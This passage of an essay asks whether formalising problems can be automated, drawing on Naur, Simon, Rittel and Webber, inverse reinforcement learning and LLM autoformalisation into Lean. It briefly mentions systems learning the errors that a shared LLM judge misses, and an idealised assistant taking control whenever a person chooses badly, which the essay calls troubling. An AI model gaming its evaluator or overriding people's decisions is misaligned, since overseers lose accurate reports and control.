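This reply creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes to automate only the solving. Someone must decide whether the height limit is acceptable or whether the wild cards are welcome, and these decisions arise during the solving, as they did at Yamanashi when no rota met all the strict requirements. A machine that solves problems must at least be able to report such discoveries in terms its user understands. Chad Fowler, in *The Phoenix Architecture*, sees little reason to think that giving the description to an LLM instead of a programmer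 removes that difficulty. One of his examples is a result that is logically correct but unusable because it takes eleven seconds to arrive. The sorting specification likewise allows insertion sort, which is slow on long lists.

Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that teams produced good software both when they wrote a specification before the program and when they built a rough prototype first. In both cases, the final program was the team's second careful pass through the problem, and Berry and Wing suggested that this might matter more than anything else about the methods. If so, writing a specification is valuable partly because it is a first attempt at solving the problem.

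### Knowledge that stays with the programmers

Naur (1985) went further in *Programming as Theory Building*. He thought that programmers mainly produce their own understanding, rather than a program or a specification. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

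His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written a good compiler for one language. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the full program text, extensive documentation and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, even though the documentation discussed them at length. Group A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

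Naur argues, roughly, that programs have to change as the world does, and that a good change depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does. In his view, nobody can state criteria for this kind of resemblance, any more than for the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. So the knowledge of how to change a program well cannot be written down, and it stays with people who have worked on the program.

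The compiler story is more persuasive about design than about specification. Naur notes that there are usually many correct ways to make a change, and that they differ greatly in quality. Group B's clumsy additions might have translated every program in the larger language correctly. If so, the specification was adequate, and the knowledge missing from the documents was about the solution. The evidence is also thin, since it consists of two cases that Naur had experienced or heard about from people involved.

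A programmer also has to decide which parts of the world are relevant to the program, and Naur thinks that only someone who understands the whole world can do that. On the ward, B's child matters to the rota and the colour of B's car doesn't, but no rule written in advance would sort every such fact correctly. This is a good argument against reducing formalisation to a set of rules, but a much weaker one against machines doing it, since trained networks already do many things for which nobody wrote the rules. One can test whether an LLM can have a theory of a program, for instance by giving it group B's task and asking group A to judge its proposals.

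### Problems that people understand by trying to solve them

Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) makes the most radical objection. It contrasts "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, with the "wicked" problems of public policy. One can write down everything the solver of a tame problem needs to know, but the paper claims that this is impossible for a wicked problem, because the relevant information depends on which solutions one has in mind.

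Rittel and Webber concluded that formulating a wicked problem and conceiving a solution are the same process. Their example is poverty. If poverty means low income, its cause may be a weak economy or a lack of skills among workers. If the cause is a lack of skills, the problem includes whatever is wrong with the schools. If the cause is poor health, it includes the health services. Each diagnosis already points towards a remedy, so collecting all the relevant information in advance would require a complete list of possible solutions, which does not exist.

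The ward's problem looks tame because somebody has decided that it is about sharing out four nights. Suppose someone asks instead why a night is three times as hard for B, and the hospital arranges night-time childcare that reduces B's hardship to 1 unit per night. Every rota now has a total hardship of 4, and a rota of two nights each also gives the smallest worst burden and equal numbers of nights. That rota meets all three definitions of "fair" that conflicted before, so the ward no longer has to choose between them. Nobody would find this solution by studying the original model, because childcare isn't one of its variables.

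But the conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Needing some idea of a solution to formulate a problem doesn't mean that formulating the problem solves it. "Improve the mental health services" gives a direction and leaves nearly all the work to do. The impossibility claim is also about a complete formulation that anticipates every question, but people often make progress with a partial one that they revise.

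Rittel and Webber themselves separate specifying a problem from solving it when they discuss optimisation models. They say that setting up the solution space, the constraints and the measure of performance is the wicked part, and very likely more essential than the search for the best solution that follows. This fits an argument that formalisation is hard and must happen repeatedly, but not the claim that it is identical to solving.

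Their other warnings are harder to answer. A planner can't easily undo a motorway built to see how it works, so trying things out is difficult where it would teach the most. A wicked problem also has no point at which it is finished, and planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience. An AI system that learns what people want by making attempts would face the same difficulty in trying things out, except where it can use a simulation or show people drafts.

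### Simon's argument that machines could do both

In the same year, Herbert Simon drew almost the opposite conclusion from similar observations. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) agreed that the world rarely presents well-structured problems, and even said that there are hardly any, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalised. But he thought ordinary computing processes could do the structuring.

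He began with strict requirements for a well-structured problem. It must have a definite test that a machine can apply to proposed solutions, and a problem space that represents every state and move the solver might consider. Any knowledge the solver acquires must fit into that space. If the problem involves the physical world, the representation must predict the effects of actions accurately. All this must take a practical amount of computation.

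Even chess does not meet this standard, because a program can only maximise an approximate score and each reply by the opponent gives it a new problem. Proving theorems does not meet it either, because a problem that is hopeless in one space may become easy if the solver brings in knowledge from another, as with the colouring of the chessboard.

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The architect starts with a few needs and a budget from the client, but no test for a good design. Thinking about a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, the structure brings to mind utilities, and these bring to mind a heating system. The architect then recalls or looks up requirements for the heating, such as keeping the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 outside. The heating is now a fairly well-structured problem, but solving it changes the design and brings up further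 considerations. The problem as a whole is therefore ill structured, even though the architect is solving a well-structured problem at each step.

Simon thought two mechanisms were enough for this. One solves the current subproblem. The other detects familiar features of the situation and retrieves constraints, goals and alternatives from a large memory. Programs of the time already did both on a small scale. A chess program from the 1950s, for example, had separate routines that proposed moves when they detected features relevant to a particular goal, such as king safety. Simon concluded that AI needed no new kind of process to deal with ill-structured problems.

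Simon accepted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem and only a fraction into what comes after. But he also argued that structuring can't be all the real work. If it were, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be difficult, because the rest could reuse its structure, yet anyone with a good rota model still needs a solver every month.

The argument had an obvious gap in 1973 because it relies on a large memory that existing programs lacked. LLMs probably fill much of that gap, since they have learned from more text than any architect could read. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, reviewed four decades of later research and agreed with Simon that the same principles apply to all problems, but added that they apply differently as problems become less structured.

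Simon noted that a designer may satisfy a requirement early on and later break it without ever noticing. The process also doesn't guarantee that the requirements it retrieves are the client's. Handbooks largely agree about heating but not about what "fair" means, so a machine that picks one criterion of fairness from its memory has made the problem well structured without finding out what the ward wants. Simon remarks that the more distinguished the architect, the less people expect the client to provide the constraints. This may be acceptable when the client has chosen the architect for their taste, but it is less obviously acceptable when a machine is drawing up rotas.

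### Two early programs

Researchers began automating part of the first step well before LLMs. STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote for his doctorate at MIT in 1964, solved algebra problems stated in a restricted form of English. One problem was to find how many customers Tom gets if he runs 45 advertisements and the number of customers is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements.

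STUDENT broke such a text into simple sentences by matching patterns. It treated words such as "is", "twice" and "square" as mathematical symbols, and the phrases between them as names of unknown quantities. If x stands for "the number of customers Tom gets" and y for "the number of advertisements he runs", the text becomes x = 2(0.2y)² and y = 45, so Tom gets 162 customers. If the equations were not enough, the program could look up stored facts, such as that distance equals speed times time, or prompt the user for more information.

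STUDENT worked because it needed no concept of what a customer is, but this also limited it. Because it always treated "times" as multiplication, it would read "the number of times I went to the movies" as the product of "the number of" and "I went to the movies". Word-by-word translation also can't detect nonsense. For example, if someone saws a board into two pieces, one two-thirds as long as the whole board and the other four feet longer than the first, the equations follow directly from the words but give the board a length of −12 feet.

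UNDERSTAND, which John Hayes and Simon described in 1974, dealt with puzzles instead of equations. Simon's 1973 paper describes it as a system that reads instructions in ordinary language and constructs input for a program like the General Problem Solver. That program, which Simon had developed with Newell, needed a description of the goal, terms for describing situations, and a set of moves with the conditions for using each. It looked for moves that reduced the differences between the current situation and the goal.

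The best-known text for UNDERSTAND describes a tea ceremony with a host and two guests. The host starts with five tasks, ranked by nobility, and all five must pass to the senior guest. A person may take over only the least noble task that another is performing, and may not take one nobler than the least noble task they already have. The program had to work out from this text that a situation consists of three people's lists of tasks, that a move transfers a task from one list to another, and which transfers the rules allow. The puzzle is a disguised Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for five discs takes 31 moves.

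Simon claimed only that UNDERSTAND carried out the major steps of turning relatively simple ill-structured problems into well-structured ones. The puzzle texts stated the goal and the rules in full, so the program did not have to find out what anyone wanted. It also took its representation from the wording and did not look for one that made the puzzle easier. Given a description of the mutilated chessboard, such a program would have represented the squares and dominoes, but the colours only if the text mentioned them.

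## Arguments that formalisation cannot be automated

Researchers showed with STUDENT and UNDERSTAND that a program can do some formalisation, but there are several arguments that no machine could ever do all of it. People formalise problems, however imperfectly, so an argument that applies equally to people can't show that the work must be left to people.

### Uncomputable tasks

The theory of computation seems to offer the quickest proof.

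1. People can describe tasks in ordinary language that no computer can carry out.
2. A formal language for computers can express only tasks that a computer can carry out.
3. So some descriptions have no translation into such a language, and no program can translate every description.

The standard example is the halting problem, Turing's task of telling whether any given program will stop. But this task is easy to formalise. "Program p stops on input x" means that there is a whole number t such that p, started on x, has stopped after t steps. A computer can check any particular t by running p for that long, and the whole statement takes one line in a proof assistant. No program can settle every statement of this form, but that is a limit on solving the problem, not on formalising it. The argument's second premise is wrong because someone can write a specification for a task that nobody can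 carry out.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed the similar question of whether a given machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. He accepted that every question-answering machine will get some questions like this wrong or never answer them, but pointed out that nobody had proved people free of such limits. He added that a person may outdo one particular machine but not all machines at once, and that a different machine might answer the question correctly.

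Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more relevant to formalisation because it limits checking. If a property depends on what programs do, not on how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can tell, for every program, whether it has the property. Suppose a checker C could tell whether any program always returns the rota with the least total hardship. For any program p and input x, we can write a program Q that runs p on x, ignores the result, and then finds the right rota by trying every candidate. Q returns the right rota if and only if p stops on x. C could therefore solve the halting problem, so C can't exist.

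Rice's theorem implies that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it meets its specification. Similarly, no program can always tell whether two formal statements about whole numbers are equivalent, which affects anyone who wants to check a machine's formalisation against an expert's. But people have no general method either, and they rarely need one, because programmers try to write programs whose correctness they can explain. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes returns "don't know".

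A better version of the argument would be about what formal languages can express. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that the language of arithmetic can't define which of its own statements are true. A richer language can define truth for the statements of arithmetic, but not for its own. So no single formal language can express every exact idea. But a machine can move to a richer language, as a mathematician would.

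### The informal starting point

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked efforts to prove programs correct. One of their objections was that the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too. One could try to extend this objection into an argument against automating formalisation.

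1. What a person wants is at first informal.
2. A specification is formal.
3. The step from informal to formal must itself be informal.
4. Computers carry out only formal steps.
5. So no computer can take that step.

De Millo and colleagues did not conclude that formalisation cannot be automated, and this does not follow from their argument. "Informal" can describe either how a formalisation is produced or how it is shown to be faithful. An LLM that turns a request into a rota model does arithmetic on numbers that stand for the words of the request, so its procedure is entirely formal, as STUDENT's was. But a proof that the rota model is faithful to the request cannot be formal, as Mensfelt and colleagues also argued.

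People can, however, accept without proof that a formal definition matches an informal idea. De Millo and colleagues begin their paper with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how someone proposing a precise definition of logical correctness would show that it matched his own vague idea of it. Logicians faced the same difficulty in the 1930s, when Turing and Alonzo Church each proposed an exact definition of what a person can compute by following rules. Neither proved that his definition matched the intuitive idea. Nearly everyone accepts the definitions because they turned out to be equivalent to each other and to several others, and nobody has found a convincing counterexample.

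People can collect evidence about a machine's translations in much the same way. Suppose careful judges examine 300 randomly chosen translations and find no mistakes. If the machine got 1% of such requests wrong, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the judges can be fairly confident that the error rate on similar requests is below 1%. They may miss some kinds of mistake, but so may anyone who checks a human analyst. De Millo and colleagues argued for this standard themselves. They noted that engineers build bridges and aircraft without proving that they will work, and wrote that to an engineer "reliable" never means "perfect".

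Another of their objections is a bigger problem for AI. They argued that proving a program meets its specification is worthwhile only if people derived the two independently. If one LLM takes "fair" to mean equal numbers of nights and writes both the specification and the program on that reading, the proof will succeed even if the ward meant something else. Using a different LLM for the specification helps only if the two misinterpret requests in different ways.

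Some of the paper has aged badly. De Millo and colleagues held that a verification is worthless unless people can read and understand it, yet mathematicians now use proof assistants to check formal proofs far too long for anyone to read. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that a colleague of the computer scientist Harry Lewis accused the paper of "polemical overreach" when Lewis chose it for a collection of classics. These criticisms don't affect the point about the informal start, because that point doesn't depend on how good verification becomes.

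### Missing information

Ordinary requests are often ambiguous in several ways at once, and the possible readings multiply.

1. A request with ten independent ambiguities, each with two readings, has 2^10 = 1,024 readings in all.
2. The text of the request doesn't determine which of them the person meant.
3. A machine has only the text.
4. So the machine can't know what the person meant.

Some readings are usually more likely than others, and a machine rarely has only the text to go on. A machine that draws up a rota may also have last year's rotas, the hospital's rules and a general knowledge of how wards work. Suppose that the usual reading of each ambiguity is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. A machine that always chooses the usual reading will then get all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95^10), compared with about 0.1% for a guess if all 1,024 readings were equally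 likely. If the usual reading is right 99% of the time, the 60% rises to about 90%. People presumably rely on similar defaults, and they sometimes guess wrong too.

The machine can also settle ten such ambiguities by asking the person ten yes-or-no questions. It could often do this with one question, by listing its ten assumptions and asking if any are wrong. If each default is right 95% of the time, the person would approve the whole list about six times in ten. The machine can ignore differences that don't affect the result. For the ward's four nights, minimising the worst burden and minimising the gap between burdens lead to the same rota, so nobody has to choose between them this month.

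However, a machine can only ask about gaps it has noticed. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave LLMs problems about people's preferences, some of which had no definite answer, either because the preferences were incomplete or because no solution of the required kind existed. State-of-the-art LLMs systematically failed to distinguish these from problems with a definite answer, even in tasks that only involved verification. This is a serious practical weakness, and it probably leads LLMs to fill gaps that they should ask about. But the argument from missing information does not imply that later systems must share it.

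Sometimes the missing information doesn't exist yet. If nobody on the ward has thought about whether last month's night shifts should count, more context won't provide the answer. Asking the staff then makes them decide. An AI system can ask as well as a human analyst can, but it may not have the right to make the decision for them.

### Inferring aims from behaviour

If people leave things out when they say what they want, a machine could watch what they do instead. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a basic obstacle to this when the person makes mistakes.

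1. What people do depends on what they want and on how they choose.
2. Any aim is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable way of choosing.
3. A preference for simple explanations doesn't single out the right combination.
4. So behaviour and simplicity together don't determine what a person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. A planner p, which contains all the person's reasoning and biases, maps a reward function R to a policy. An explanation of the person is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has the complete policy π, so observing the person further would give it no new information.

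The second premise holds because, for any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always returns π. Less artificial explanations can conflict too. Suppose the head nurse always gives A three of the four nights and B one.

| How she chooses | What she wants | Best rota for her aim (nights for A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | To spare the worse-off nurse | 3, 1 |
| Picks the worst option for her aim | To burden the worse-off nurse as much as possible | 0, 4 |
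| Follows a habit, whatever her aim | Nothing | Any |
| Picks the best option | To do exactly what she does | 3, 1 |
| Gives in when B complains | Equal numbers of nights | 2, 2 |

All five explanations fit what the head nurse does. In physics, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, it makes no practical difference which of two theories is right if they always make the same predictions. It matters here because a machine meant to help the head nurse has to identify which rota would serve her aim. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier worst-case result. Whatever policy the machine follows on someone's behalf, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

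Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Saying that the head nurse wants to do exactly what she does adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour, so this explanation is about as simple as any can be. Saying that she wants to burden the worse-off nurse and always picks the worst option for that aim is about as simple as the sensible explanation, because it only reverses the sign of both her aim and her way of choosing.

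A realistic explanation, by contrast, has to include the strength of each of her biases in each situation, so it is probably longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that it is longer. Their proofs also rely on the mild assumption that operations such as reversing a sign are short in the chosen programming language.

Looking inside someone's head would not necessarily reveal what they want. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want the opposite, to flatter him by losing, and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. The procedure in her head could reveal which aim she has, but only to someone who already knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

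Yet people judge each other's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result also applies to people, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The researchers call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They conclude that a machine needs some of these assumptions too, and hope a small set will be enough for it to infer the rest from data.

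Asking people what they want does not remove the theorem's need for a normative assumption. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, an unreviewed preprint, consider two possible worlds in which a person leaves the same record but prefers different actions. More of the same record can't distinguish the two worlds, but a declaration by the person or an added assumption can. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, however, speech is also behaviour, so a head nurse who always acted against her own aims might also always misstate them. Believing what she says therefore already involves a normative assumption, though a reasonable one.

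A machine can use such assumptions without anyone writing them down. LLMs learn from a huge amount of text in which people explain each other's actions, and they probably reproduce many of the same judgements. The engineers add the normative assumption when they choose to treat those judgements as correct. But this doesn't help where people's judgements differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people from different cultures explained the same behaviour differently, and people described their own values differently when the order of questions changed. If the ward's staff disagree about whether the head nurse is being kind to B or giving in to her, a machine that has learned from people like them has no agreed answer to copy.

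### Know-how that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on know-how and a feel for the situation that people can't reduce to rules. His argument applies naturally to formalisation.

1. Formalising a problem takes know-how, such as a sense of which facts matter.
2. Nobody can state this know-how completely as rules.
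3. A computer can do only what someone has stated as rules.
4. So a computer can't formalise problems as people do.

The cases of Naur's programmers and the head nurses at Yamanashi are good evidence for the first two premises. The third premise is false of networks that learn from examples, though it was reasonable when programmers had to write out every step.

Turing had already replied to a similar argument in 1950. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how their bodies respond. He argued that people could obey such laws without having a complete set of rules, and that failing to find the laws would not show that there were none. He illustrated this with a small program he had written,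 which answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, offer a version that doesn't depend on hand-written rules.

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
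3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer can equal human intelligence.

They count trained networks as mathematical models, so the success of training doesn't refute their third premise. In earlier work they applied the same reasoning to conversation, where people's intentions keep shifting as they talk. If they are right, no machine could replace the Yamanashi team in its discussions with the nurses.

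Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the second premise by appealing to non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. *Why machines will still not rule the world* illustrates a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 0.9 of the original sum (1.5 × 0.6). Over a long game, nearly every player loses about 5% a round, even though the average over all players keeps growing.

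Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, and that a machine will therefore always meet situations that don't follow the statistical pattern of its training data. They conclude that good results in training and testing don't guarantee good results later. This is correct, but a machine can do well without a guarantee, and people have to measure how well it does when conditions change. A head nurse who moves to a new ward has no guarantee of doing well either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence.

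The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, doubts that people cope as well as this reply requires. People rely on rough and often mistaken approximations when they face hurricanes or stock market crashes, and the best approximations for hurricanes are computer models. If such approximations are enough for coping, a machine can cope without an adequate model, and if they aren't, people can't cope either.

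Simon also separates copying a particular brain from building something of the same type. Meteorologists may never be able to predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Saba (2022), in a review also called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, finds much of the book convincing but makes the related objection that engineers can build systems they can't model. A program that rewrites itself as it runs may be impossible to predict mathematically, yet an ordinary computer can run it.

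Saba adds that "never" is a very long time, since someone may discover the missing mathematics. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that this would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith went further and wrote that they don't think the human mind can create such mathematics, but they offered no proof.

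Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. The recent solutions to Erdős problems count against this, since nobody had published those proofs for a machine to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics isn't an open environment that changes as people act in it, so a long conversation with a client would be a fairer test. They also concede that the flaws they find in AI benchmarks don't prove that machines lack general intelligence. Even if nobody can build a complete model of a head nurse, a machine may not need one to draft a rota, ask her what is wrong with it and try again.

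### Who is entitled to decide

Even if a machine could predict exactly which definition of "fair" the ward would settle on after a month of discussion, one could still object to letting it decide.

1. Formalising a problem includes deciding what counts as a solution.
2. That decision belongs to the people whose problem it is.
3. Predicting someone's decision doesn't give one the right to make it for them.
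4. So a machine can't complete the formalisation unless those people authorise it.

Alpay and Alpay build a similar distinction into a security model for an assistant that can read a person's diaries, messages and earlier AI summaries. The model labels each record by type, such as an observation, a feeling, someone's interpretation or a declaration. It stores the rules that the assistant acts on elsewhere, and only the owner can change them, through a separate, signed act. A diary entry such as "I should agree" doesn't count as consent, even if it is sincere. In the main example, someone enjoys the company of church members but has not decided on baptism, and the assistant must not treat that enjoyment as a decision about baptism. Similarly, if the head nurse on the ward remarks in an email that two nights each would be simplest, the email is good evidence of what she thinks, but she hasn't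 yet decided anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann show why better inference doesn't remove this problem. In their framework, a machine that served a person's aims as well as possible would take control whenever that person chose badly. They regard this as a troubling consequence of their argument, and note that their mathematics doesn't yet include a concept of self-determination.

Under this argument, machines can still propose definitions, work out what each would mean for A and B, and predict complaints. People can also delegate the decision itself. A ward might authorise a machine to choose the standard of fairness, much as some clients let a distinguished architect set the constraints. Someone at the hospital would presumably still have to answer for the result.

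It is harder to say what counts as authorisation. A head nurse can approve a model that she doesn't understand, and Alpay and Alpay state that their system cannot prevent coerced approval or manipulation. The head nurse may also have no right to decide for A and B, who have to work the nights. In some problems, though, there is hardly anything to authorise. Once a mathematician has asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, nobody's wishes affect what counts as a correct answer.

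### Ability, certainty and entitlement

The computability argument supports a limit on ability, mainly the ability to solve and check problems, and gives no reason to think that people are exempt. Missing information limits what anyone can do with a request's text alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows a limit on what anyone can infer from behaviour without further assumptions. Landgrebe and Smith claim a limit on machines' ability, but their argument mostly supports a limit on certainty. De Millo and colleagues' point that formalisation starts from something informal also supports a limit on certainty, because it rules out a proof that a formal statement says what someone meant. Only the argument from authority concerns whether a machine is entitled to formalise a problem, and it would apply even to a machine that did so better than any person.

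## Translating mathematical problems into formal statements

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to automate formalisation. A theorem or textbook exercise usually states its problem in full, using terms with agreed definitions, and the machine does not have to discover anyone's preferences. It only has to write the statement in a language such as Lean and make sure that the formal version means the same as the original. LLMs have become good at writing formal statements, but checking that the meaning is preserved is surprisingly hard.

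### From a sentence to a Lean statement

Suppose an LLM has to translate the sentence "Subtracting 1 from a whole number and then adding 1 gives back the same number" into Lean. It first drafts the statement n − 1 + 1 = n, with a placeholder where the proof would go. Lean requires every variable to have a type, which fixes what kind of object the variable stands for, so the LLM also has to choose a type for n. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) are a reasonable choice for "whole number".

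Lean then checks that the draft is well formed, roughly meaning that every name in it exists and every operation applies to objects of the right type. If the check fails, the pipeline sends Lean's error messages back to the LLM, which revises the draft until the errors are gone. *MathAdv* (2026) describes such a loop and calls LLM formalisations made without one "highly unreliable".

Lean accepts the draft about n at the first attempt, but the statement is false. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 0 − 1 is 0. At n = 0, the left-hand side is therefore 0 + 1 = 1, while the right-hand side is 0. If n is an integer, the same formula is true for every n. Lean accepts the version with natural numbers because it is meaningful, even though it doesn't mean the same as the original sentence.

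The pipeline therefore needs a separate check that the formal statement is faithful to the original problem. The available methods are all versions of V, the computable approximation of sameness of meaning that Mensfelt and colleagues describe.

One method is back-translation, which *Beyond the Library* (2026) applies to the main theorems of research papers. An LLM translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original text. This can reveal a missing condition, but it would probably miss the error about n, because the natural back-translation, "for every natural number n, n − 1 + 1 = n", looks right to anyone who reads the minus sign in the usual way.

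Another method is to have a second LLM compare the two statements and grade the match. A judge that accounts for how Lean subtracts can catch the error. But LLMs tend to make similar mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems. *MathForm* (2026) uses the same judging prompt to select the training data, supply part of the reward during training and evaluate the finished system. If the judge misses a type of error, the system can learn to make it, and the evaluation won't detect it.

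If an expert has already written a reference version, a program can try to prove in Lean that the translation and the reference imply each other. But any two true theorems imply each other, because a proof can ignore its premise and prove the conclusion directly. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, therefore require each proof to use the statement it starts from. They compared 40 expert-confirmed translations with other translations of the same sentences, making 183 pairs. The program proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 undecided.

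The reference can also be wrong. Participants on Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's discussion forum, quote a paper on another Erdős problem, number 707, which reports that an existing Lean version of the problem was subtly incorrect.

Finally, a pipeline can try to prove or disprove the statement. This catches the error about n, since n = 0 is a counterexample, but it fails for statements that are too easy to prove. Take "every number strictly between 0 and 1 is larger than its square". If the LLM again chooses the natural numbers, the Lean statement assumes that x is a natural number greater than 0 and less than 1. No such number exists, so anything follows from the hypotheses. Lean will accept a short proof that x is larger than its square, and another that x is smaller. A pipeline that treats a proof as evidence of a correct translation will keep this statement. A better check is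 to ask for an example that satisfies the hypotheses.

### Results on single statements

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) provided the starting point for current work in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*. They showed an LLM a few sample translations and had it translate competition problems for Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Of the 150 translations they examined by hand, 25.3% were perfect. Even so, training on machine-translated problems raised the share of a set of competition problems that a theorem prover could solve from 29.6% to 35.2%.

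Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used the same idea on a far larger scale. An LLM turned about a million problems in ordinary language into tens of millions of formal ones, and AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove them. Faithful translation mattered little during training, because a mistranslated problem is still a legitimate exercise. It mattered much more at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where people translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a second system solved the geometry problem, for a combined score at silver-medal level.

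Zhang and colleagues measured how often translations are well formed and how often they are also faithful. They used 227 statements from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. They accepted a translation if it was well formed and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest models. Using it alone for the older systems would have made little difference to their results.

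| System | Well formed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting model and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Error messages account for most of the difference between the first two rows. When GPT-5.2 received them and no other help, its well-formed translations rose from 54 to 203 and its accepted ones from 45 to 127. But the number of well-formed translations that were not accepted also rose, from 9 to 76. An LLM that keeps editing a translation until the errors stop can easily remove part of the problem's meaning.

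Three human reviewers examined all 67 well-formed translations by the system in the second row that the judges had rejected, and by majority vote confirmed 54 as unfaithful. One of these concerned a nonempty set of square matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The textbook says that such a set contains the identity matrix, and assumes that its matrices are invertible. Lean's library Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, much as Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. One of the two judges gave this translation full marks, and so did one of the three reviewers.

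The judges are reasonably accurate overall. Zhang and colleagues had the same three people review 59 translations by Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic. The automatic criterion agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of the translations, and pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91%. The majority judged 47 of the translations faithful and 53 well formed.

For the newest models, a judge of this quality is no longer good enough. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If a system gets 300 out of 1,000 translations wrong, the judge rejects 270 of those and 70 good ones, so most rejections are real errors. If the system gets only 10 wrong, the judge rejects 9 of them and 99 good ones. Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their well-formed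 translations, but two other LLM-based checks reviewed these more closely and found translation errors in only four.

The true rates for both models are therefore probably above 83%. This estimate is uncertain because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work, and the textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. However, some of the evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 graded two translations of the same sentence differently even though the two were proved equivalent in Lean.

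Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen wrote in *Thinking Machines* (January 2026) that autoformalisation was "still far from solved". That was fair for the systems they could have tested, but it now looks out of date for single statements from a university textbook.

### When the text itself is wrong

Of the 227 textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues extracted, 18 were false as written or had lost context during extraction. An LLM can translate such a statement literally or repair it, and a judge may object to either. So even in mathematics, it is fairly often wrong to assume that somebody has already stated the problem in full.

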